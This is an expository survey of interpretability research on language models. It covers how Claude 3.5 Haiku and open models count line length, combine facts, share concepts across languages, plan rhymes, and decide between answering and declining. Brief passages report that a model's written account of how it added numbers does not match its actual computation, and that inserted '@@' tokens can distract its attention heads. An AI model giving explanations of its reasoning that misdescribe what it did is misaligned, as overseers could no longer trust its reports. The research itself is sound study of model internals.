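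Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process that gave it no insight into the method. In some later examples, the written reasoning comes before the answer and still does not match the computation.

### Keeping track of a line's length

In much of the text that models learn from, such as emails and source code, lines break at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a model has to work out how long the current line is, because the prompt doesn't state the length the way it states the numbers in a sum. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published in October 2025, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

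In the main example, the lines have at most 50 characters. The last line has reached 42 characters and ends "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which would take the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so the model predicts a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits. The model receives only tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains, so it has to estimate the length of the line so far, compare it with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

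The team rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features whose activation depended on the position in the line. Using a crosscoder, another relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found ten. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and features active later in the line covered wider ranges. At most positions two features were active, and their relative strengths gave a more exact count than either alone.

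These overlaps suggested that the features were pieces of something continuous. The researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lay along a twisting curve, a continuous shape that researchers call a manifold. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The ten features sit at intervals along the curve, and mixing neighbouring features nearly reproduces it. Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve in much the same way, although some features also split by line width.

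The model stores the count along a curve in six dimensions, though a linear probe could wrongly suggest a straight line because it predicted the count very well (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect). With 150 evenly spaced points on a line, the vector for the last would be 150 times as long as that for the first. If the model kept the lengths similar, neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps the vectors similar in length and neighbouring counts distinguishable using only six.

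Heads in the first two layers construct the curve together. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the last line break and promotes counts of 5 to 20. Once it stops attending to the line break, it promotes a count of about 40, then adjusts the estimate up or down depending on whether the recent tokens are long or short. Other heads do the same over different distances. Five heads in the first layer give a good estimate (an R² of 0.93), and adding the second layer's heads raises this to 0.97.

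### How attention compares two lengths

The width of earlier lines lies on a similar curve, which the model stores at the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, compare it with the current count. A small invented example shows why curves help. Suppose both quantities lie on a circle, with 2° per character. A width of 50 is then at 100° and a count of 42 at 84°. A head that rotates the count forward by 10° before comparing the two gets a match of:

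cos(2° × (width − count − 5))

The match is best when 5 characters remain, whatever the line width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply the two. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, and so would a count of 30 and a width of 70, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 40 in the second.

The real boundary heads do something similar in more dimensions. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One boundary head's query and key weights transform them so that the similarity reaches nearly 1 when the count is slightly below the width. Another head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. A single boundary head's output may be similar on both sides of its peak. For example, one head's output did not distinguish 5 remaining characters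 from 17. Several heads with different offsets resolve the ambiguity.

In its late layers, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. In the aluminum example, the most influential feature in the graph represented words that would exceed the line. Its strongest inputs came from a "say aluminum" feature and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

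### Moving the count and distracting the heads

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the six dimensions from an early layer. This made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. They then changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count. Doing this in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar change to the two dimensions that hold the remaining space also worked.

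The team also used the mechanism to mislead the model. They noticed that some heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended instead to "@@", a marker in records of changes to source code, where restarting the count can make sense. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code or were delimiters, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to be more disruptive. This correlation supports the account of the heads, though the strings may also have affected the prediction in other ways.

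### What the features added

The researchers had first tried to explain line breaking with probes and patching alone, and failed. They didn't know that the model kept the current count and the line width separate, or that it stored the width only at line breaks. Features led them to the right quantities, which supports the argument that dictionaries are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the differences between them became clear only on the rewrapped texts, where the team controlled every width.

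Once the researchers had found the curve, they could describe the mechanism as a rotation instead of a long list of connections between individual features. They call the extra effort of understanding a mechanism through many small pieces a "complexity tax". Goodfire's overview of such findings, *the world inside neural networks*, lists similar shapes for other quantities, with loops for days of the week and months and smooth curves for years.

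It is less clear how far the line-breaking mechanism extends to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which applies the same set-up to open models, reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. Even for Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, or how it handles words of more than one token. The geometric method also requires a quantity that researchers can vary and measure, so the team had to rely on features alone for the part of the computation that chooses "aluminum".

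## Intermediate concepts from Dallas to Austin and one question in three languages

Researchers can vary quantities such as sums and line lengths one step at a time, but they can't do this with most facts. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model can combine two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find out how.

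### Two paths to "Austin"

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. Both groups then activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Both paths add to the same logit, so the answer comes partly from two-step reasoning and partly from a direct association.

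The team tested the graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected Texas. Suppressing "say a capital" itself made the model continue with something other than a capital.

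The team then tried to change the state the model used to reach its answer. If the prompt mentions Oakland instead of Dallas, the graph has California features in place of the Texas ones, and these lead to "Sacramento". When the team suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with other places, including some outside the United States. Places that were not US states needed stronger activation to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this circuit.

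### What the answer "Sacramento" proves

An active Texas feature shows that the model represents Texas, but the model may not use that feature to produce its answer. If the answer came entirely from a memorized link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the Texas feature with a California one should not change it. A swap also tests a more specific prediction than suppression does, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin" but few would make it answer "Sacramento".

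However, a successful swap does not show how much of the original answer came through Texas. Suppose two models both give "Austin" a logit of 8. In model A, 6 points come through Texas and 2 through the shortcut. In model B, only 1 point comes through Texas and 7 come through the shortcut. Removing the Texas features and adding California features, which do the same for "Sacramento" as the Texas features did for "Austin", gives these logits:

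| Strength of California features | Model A: "Austin" | Model A: "Sacramento" | Model B: "Austin" | Model B: "Sacramento" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Eight times normal | 2 | 48 | 7 | 8 |

An intervention at eight times the normal strength makes both models answer "Sacramento", although model B hardly used Texas in the original run. The strength of the intervention therefore matters as much as the new answer when interpreting the result.

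Other models seem to use the same two paths. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report that the much smaller Gemma 2 2B also activates Texas features and then "say Austin" features, and that it uses shortcuts as well.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the circuit among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Haiku. This match is partly a result of how they chose the neurons. Their steering results are stronger evidence, because changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. For most of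 them, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, as if the model had stopped after the first step.

### How often models combine two facts

Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model would naturally learn a shortcut between them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models answer multi-step questions without such shortcuts. One type of question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The researchers kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared together in a collection of about 4.8 billion documents, and excluded cases where a model might simply guess. By their analysis, models could use shortcuts to answer 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset.

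They then measured how often models that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the intermediate answer. Among 41 models, the best succeeded more than 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 6% of the time when it was a year. The figure for countries is less certain, since only 166 of the 7,232 questions were of that type. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did much better, and the type of intermediate answer mattered less.

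These figures do not show what happens inside a model when it succeeds. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied this in Llama 3 3B, using two-step tasks such as finding a word's antonym and translating it into Spanish. They measured how highly the intermediate answer ranked among all tokens using the logit lens, which treats the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final vector and calculates a logit for every token. The Jacobian lens is a later method for reading such intermediate concepts.

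In 82% of the examples that the model solved correctly, the intermediate answer either ranked first or second at some layer or never reached the top ten. Which happened depended largely on the task. The English antonym almost always appeared before its Spanish translation, but when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. The model tended to skip the intermediate step in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding came close to the answer's output vector (r² = 0.65). Skipping the step did not make the model much less accurate, since the visibility of the intermediate answer explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks.

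The logit lens could miss an intermediate answer that the model represents in some other form. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method, and their interventions also supported the distinction. But the lens does not measure how much an intermediate answer contributes. On the Dallas prompt, it might clearly show "Texas" even if most of the logit for "Austin" came from the shortcut.

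Khandelwal and Pavlick also counted how often models failed to combine two steps they could do separately. Across four tasks, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed in 72% of cases, and the largest, with 405 billion, failed in 39%. The largest model did no better than the one with 70 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, failed in 18% of cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which does not.

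The order of the layers may cause some of these failures. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues found that models resolve the two steps in different layers and at different token positions. For example, if a model links states to their capitals in layers 10 to 15 but the Texas features become active only in layer 16, no remaining layer can use them to find the capital. Biran and colleagues proposed correcting such failures with "backpatching", which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one so that the layers in between process it again.

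Writing out "Texas" should have a similar effect, because the word then enters the model at the first layer as a new token. This may be one reason written reasoning helps so much. But timing probably does not explain every failure. When Llama 3 3B gave a wrong answer, the intermediate answer was often harder to detect, although Khandelwal and Pavlick found little evidence that this caused the errors.

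### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Haiku combines a concept with a language. They gave it the prompt 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese, and found very similar circuits for all three. Early features on the word for "small" represent smallness in any language. At the last token, features in the middle layers represent the request for an antonym and lead to features for largeness. Separate features, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French text, track the language and help select the right word.

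Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The model therefore represents the three prompts more similarly than it processes them. The antonym features also seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, an important step that the graphs leave out. The OpenMOSS group has since developed graphs with attention nodes, and Neuronpedia offers these for the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

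If the operation (antonym), the operand ("small") and the language are separate parts of the computation, it should be possible to change each without affecting the others. The team tried all three:

| Part changed | Features removed | Features added | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Smallness | Heat | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
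| Language | The prompt's language | Another language | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features needed about four times their normal activation to change the answer, but this threshold was similar in all three languages. Both results suggest that the languages share a mechanism.

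Arora and colleagues repeated the test in Llama 3.1 8B with six words in nine languages. They found neurons for the prompt's language, for the word's meaning in any language, and for the relevant scale, such as temperature. They found no neuron that represented "antonym" on every prompt, and none that controlled the output language by itself. The separation of language from meaning therefore seems to hold in this model too, but the evidence for a single, shared antonym operation is weaker.

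### More sharing in a larger model

To find out how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each pair of languages, they calculated the overlap at every layer:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

If 100 features are active on the English version of a paragraph, 100 on the French and 50 on both, the overlap is 50 out of 150 distinct features, or 33%. The team compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared few features in the first and last layers, and more in the middle.

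Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high. The comparison covers only two models, and researchers have to train a separate dictionary for each, so differences between the dictionaries could account for part of the gap.

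Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested whether the pattern depends on the mix of languages in the training data. They trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data. They also trained one without any English. For each feature, they calculated the share p of its activity that occurred in each language and combined the shares into a score:

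H = −Σ p log p / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one that is equally active in two and inactive in the others scores 0.43, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. The average score rose in the middle layers and fell towards the output for every mixture, including the one without English. These models had only about 178 million parameters. The larger Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern, but models with only four layers did not.

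### Whether the shared concepts lean towards English

A model can therefore develop shared concepts without English, but several studies with the logit lens suggest that these concepts lean towards English in a model trained mostly on it. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) reports that intermediate activations in Llama 2 were closer to the English version of the next word than to the correct word in the prompt's language. In *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), English tokens dominated the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2 even when the prompt was in Chinese. BLOOM, another multilingual model, had a more varied mix of languages.

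Llama 2 could produce these results without translating its input into English. The logit lens outputs only tokens, so even a language-neutral concept appears as a word in some language. Suppose a shared feature for largeness adds 3 to the logit of "large" and 2 to that of the French "grand", and a French feature in a later layer adds another 2 to "grand". Halfway through the model, the lens would show "large". The final answer would be "grand", and the model would not have used an English word as an intermediate step.

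Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Haiku. Its shared features for largeness often have stronger direct effects on English words than on their equivalents in other languages. The other languages rely more on features that promote a particular word in that language. The features for English quotation marks mostly act indirectly, by suppressing other features that lower the logit of "large" and raise those of its equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. *Do Llamas Work in English?* takes the compatible view that English may serve as a pivot through its meanings rather than its words. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) also suggests that the common medium may be concepts instead of English words, since models use the same representations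 for grammatical concepts in very different languages.

The lean towards English is not uniform. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes the shared space as largely English-centric, but reports that models differ and that non-lexical words do not necessarily pass through it. Harrasse and colleagues likewise found that the circuits for determiners, such as "the", remained mostly language-specific. Some languages also share less than others. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), Japanese and Korean sentences did not fully converge with those in the other languages, even in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B.

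These findings are stronger evidence for an English default in some models than for a hidden translation into English. The default's apparent strength may also depend on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines whether the probes behind such claims agree when applied to the same activations.

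## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the line-breaking example, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the word "aluminum" before producing it and broke the line first because the word would not fit. Looking further ahead is useful in poetry, since the last word of a line has to rhyme and the words before it have to lead there. A model could improvise, starting with plausible words and looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

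### Planning, predicting and searching

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning by two conditions. A model plans forward if it represents a word before the step that produces it, and this representation causes the model to produce that word. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to choose words in between that suit the later word.

Predicting a later word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many tokens ahead, but the task needs no planning. Forward planning can also occur without the planned word influencing the words before it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from answering "Austin" later, but the next word would be "is" whatever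 the capital was.

Suppose a probe can read "rabbit" from a model's activations before the model starts a line that ends with that word. Suppressing the representation should have different effects depending on what the model does with it:

| What the model does | Effect on the last word | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| Represents "rabbit" without using it | None | None |
| Plans forward only | Changes | They suit the new ending no better than before |
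| Plans forward and backward | Changes | They now lead to the new ending |

A model that selects "rabbit" by simple association and then writes a line that leads to it meets both conditions for planning in this sense. Search, in which the model works out several possible lines and compares them, is not required.

### How Haiku arrives at "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph traced "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line. The team had expected improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the line to promote "rabbit".

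In the graph, features at the token "it" activate features for the rhyming sound, which activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. The candidate-word features have positive edges to "say rabbit" features just before the final word, and these raise the logit of "rabbit". Other features promote words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab".

The team then computed a graph for an earlier word in the line, "like". The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. The intervention changed both the ending and the words leading to it, so this couplet meets both conditions.

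To find where the plan takes effect, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This fits the graph, where the features for the planned words are active only at that token.

In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues added a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position. Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases, even though this usually spoiled the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote a line about a meadow's "verdant green" or one about "a lone white rabbit". Some lines fit the word awkwardly, such as one in a poem about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One listed success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so that feature may represent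 the animal more than the word.

The 70% measures how often Haiku follows a word that researchers insert, and it is little evidence of how often Haiku plans a word of its own. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it studied. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the words it planned. Researchers cannot tell which from the graphs.

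The experiments found two candidate rhymes active at once, but no sign that Haiku worked out a line for each and chose the better one. The more active candidate may have had more influence on the words that followed.

### Whether "carrot" is enough

Several findings suggest that the "rabbit" features are active partly because of the rhyme, and not only because the word "carrot" in the first line is associated with rabbits. The features are active at the line break and not at "carrot", where a simple association should appear first. Features for "habit", which rhymes with "grab it" but has little to do with carrots, are active in the same place. The "green" experiments also worked in poems that mention neither carrots nor rabbits, which shows that Haiku can write towards a word that the first line does not suggest.

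The association between "carrot" and "rabbit" probably still helps to explain why the model chose "rabbit" over "habit". Replacing "carrot" with an unrelated word would show how much the association contributes. But planning depends on how the candidate word affects the line, however that candidate arose. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the middle of the line, which would be evidence of planning even if "carrot" were the only reason for those features.

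In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the first line of the carrot couplet to a smaller model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. It continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", ending with "habit" instead of "rabbit".

### A model that sometimes improvises

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test that could distinguish planning from improvisation on any task. They used sparse autoencoder features and required a planning feature to meet two conditions. First, it must promote a later token, meaning the token is among those whose logits the feature's direction raises most. Second, subtracting the feature at an early position must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. If a feature promotes a later token but affects the output only just before that token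 is produced, they count it as improvisation.

No feature passed this test on the carrot couplet. Gemma had features for sounds such as "et" and others for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features promoting "habit" mattered only when the model was about to write it. The sound and the theme seem to have combined at the end of the line, which is what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

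The team then ran the test on 60 short programming tasks that Gemma could solve. It classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unclassified. In one of the planning cases, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second value. Python counts positions from zero, so the program needs a "1" to refer to that value. Features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the team suppressed them, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it left out the rule and failed the task.

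The large unclassified group shows how hard the test is to apply. Some later tokens also appeared in the prompt, so the model might only have been attending to them. In other cases, steering produced nonsense, which could mean either that the team had removed a plan or that it had broken the model. The criterion for the words in between is also weaker than Hanna and Ameisen's, because it only requires those words to change, and almost any disturbance large enough to disrupt a sentence will change them.

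Gemma's base version, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. The comparison favours the tuned version because the team had chosen tasks that it solved, and 13 tasks is a small sample. The base version's failures still suggest that it can plan badly. For a formula that needed a "2", it had features for the "2" and also for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula.

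### Steering 23 models towards a new rhyme

The cost of training transcoders limits how many models researchers can study this way. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a much simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They collected first lines ending in ten different rhymes and computed a steering vector for changing one rhyme into another:

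steering vector = 1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

They took these averages over 85 lines per rhyme, at either the last word of the line or the line break. They then added the vector at only that token in new lines and let the model write the rest. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the team steered it towards rhymes with "rain", the preferred ending became "enduring sun and rain".

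Steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models normally produced the right one, except in two of the models that were worst at rhyming. By itself, this shows only forward planning, and perhaps not even that, because changing the activation at "brick" until it resembles that of "pain" is close to changing the prompt. A model that selects a rhyme only at the end of the line, using information from the earlier text, would also produce the new one.

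Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the words in between lead to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving only "And stood for years, enduring every", and had each model fill in the missing word. Nothing in this prompt calls for a rhyme, yet every model still chose a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, so the line must have been leading there. For lines written under steering, the models filled in the new rhyme about as often as they had filled in the original rhyme for ordinary lines. The first line was the same in both cases, so its topic cannot explain the difference.

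In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the information about the rhyme. During the second line, they attended to the last word of the first line and to the line break. Giving these heads their outputs from a steered run, in an otherwise unsteered model, reproduced 59–93% of steering's effect on the next word in four couplets. The heads attended to the same places throughout the line but usually affected the choice of words only towards its end. In the four couplets, the competing endings were two to five words long. This is planning over a shorter distance than a model would need to organize a whole line around its last word.

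The team also tested question answering, using pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale". In all 23 models, steering towards "whale" at the question made the model use "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. But when the question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other produced it much less often than a question about it did, so a single position holds only part of the answer.

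A harder test was the question of how many keys are left when someone had 7 and lost 4. The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. On this prompt, steering Gemma 3 27B towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. The wrong verb might have caused the wrong number, so the team also wrote "is" into the prompt without steering. The model then never answered "1". The steering vector must therefore also have affected the number directly, although its effect was much smaller on most other prompts.

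Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in language models. Their results agree with the finding in Haiku that a representation at the end of one line can shape the next, but they mostly steered a rhyming sound rather than a particular word. When they tried to make the models choose between "light" and "night", steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Haiku's plan for "rabbit" seems more specific.

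Differences between the tests may explain why the conclusion also appears to conflict with the Gemma 2 2B result. Nainani and colleagues' test required a feature for a particular later token, and they found none on one couplet, while Maar and colleagues could detect a weak tendency towards a rhyme across thousands of lines.

### Where a model keeps the rhyme

In Haiku, the planned rhyme influenced the next line through activations at the line break. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

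In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break. The probes did well on the largest models in all three families, even though the rhyming word came eight tokens later on average. On ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is. The models therefore seem to carry information about a distant word when the text requires it.

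But most of the models did not use the information at the line break. Ma and Rui patched in activations from a run on a similar line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the model switched to the other rhyme. When they replaced the activations at the line break in every layer, Gemma 3 27B switched in 67% of cases, and none of the other 13 models exceeded 7%. Replacing the activations at the last word worked in nearly all the models except the smallest.

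In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Patching the last word works in the early layers but loses most of its effect around layer 30, where patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for most of the transfer. Patching only the route through these heads produced the other rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when replacing the whole activation at the best layer. These figures come from five pairs of prompts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

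Ma and Rui treat the other models as relying on the rhyme word throughout, but this does not prove that those models improvise. A model could keep attending to "fright" while writing and still choose words that prepare for "night", as Maar and colleagues' fill-in test suggests. The patching experiment measured which rhyme came out at the end, so it shows where the rhyme information is but not how the middle of the line depends on it.

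### Forward planning without backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look for both conditions in five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest prompts were descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should choose "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct, doing so in more than 80% of these cases.

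The largest model had features for "accountant" active before it chose the article. Turning such features off made "an" less likely. Where a model had failed, multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely, even in some of the smaller models. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, so most of it must pass through features for the article rather than act on the logit of "an" directly. They also found similar planning when a model had to choose "is" or "are" before a number. There, the model is less likely to be treating the two words as a single unit, as it might with "an accountant".

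The couplet tests mostly did not show backward planning. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme. When the team suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. It also changed some of the words leading up to the rhyme. To test whether these changes helped, the team removed the last word from both the original line and the altered one, then steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from either beginning, so the altered words made it no more likely.

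The graphs show how a model can rhyme this way. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads bring forward features for the rhyming sound, and those features promote a suitable last word. The sound is available to the model from the start of the second line, but the model makes little use of it until near the end.

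Maar and colleagues tested the same Qwen3 family and did find words that led towards the rhyme. The difference may come from the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the prompt and steered it strongly towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, leaving those words as the only clue. Together, the results suggest a weak form of backward planning in these models, and Hanna and Ameisen's results for the larger ones slightly support this.

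They also found a few features that seem to be involved in planning short phrases. A "say night" feature could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When the team activated such features while the models continued simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase. But these features occurred in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly the team activated them.

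### Newer models and longer spans

Researchers have since tested newer Claude models on the carrot couplet. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for turning an activation into a written description, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 plans to end the couplet with "rabbit". According to Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the activation comes from the line break, as it did in Claude Haiku. The description is evidence that the word is present in the activation, but not that it shapes the line.

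Much of the evidence about longer texts has the same limitation. Hanna and Ameisen discuss experiments in which researchers probed a model's activations on a request for a story to predict properties of the story it would write. In other work, researchers decoded the topic of a paragraph before the model had started it. The request or the preceding text may already narrow down what comes next, so successful predictions do not prove that the model has a goal and chooses its words to reach it. Lindsey and colleagues have causal evidence from one longer case, in which Haiku works backwards from a hinted answer.

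Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning over long distances, because the model always continues from the correct text, even where it would have written something else. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" easily. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes, which may encourage planning more. These studies did not test that directly. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on measures of planning, but the tuned models also rhymed better, and planning and rhyming scores rise together.

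## Invented answers and written reasoning that does not match the computation

Language models often answer factual questions with plausible inventions, which researchers call hallucinations. Ordinary training encourages this because it teaches models to predict how text continues. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside any conversation, it continued with "Pickleball". The name is invented, but a sentence like this usually goes on to name a sport, so a guess is the best prediction.

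When a user asked the same question, Haiku apologized and wrote that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. Developers train assistants to decline in such cases during fine-tuning, a later stage of training. The team used attribution graphs to find out what determines whether the model declines.

### Refusal as the default

The graph for the first word of the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features for sport raise the logits of several sports. The other is stronger and runs through "can't answer" features, which are typically active when an assistant lacks information or questions the premise of a request. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant directly activate these "can't answer" features. Refusal therefore seems to be the default, and something has to suppress it before the model can answer. "Unfamiliar name"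 features strengthen the refusal further, and they also seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, Haiku answers "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. A group is active only if its total input is positive. Andrej Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher.

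| Name in the question | Input from conversation | Input from "unfamiliar name" | Input from "known" features | Total input to "can't answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Michael Jordan | 4 | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| Andrej Karpathy | 4 | 0 | −5 | −1 |

To test the circuit, Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known" features on the Batkin question, and the model stopped refusing and named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

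Other results fit the circuit less well. Activating the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not make the model refuse. This is compatible with the circuit if these features have much less influence than the "known" ones, as in the table, where adding 2 would still leave Jordan's total negative. But most of the interesting effects required activating features far more strongly than the original prompts did, and the team concluded that it had found only part of the mechanism.

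### A familiar name and an unknown fact

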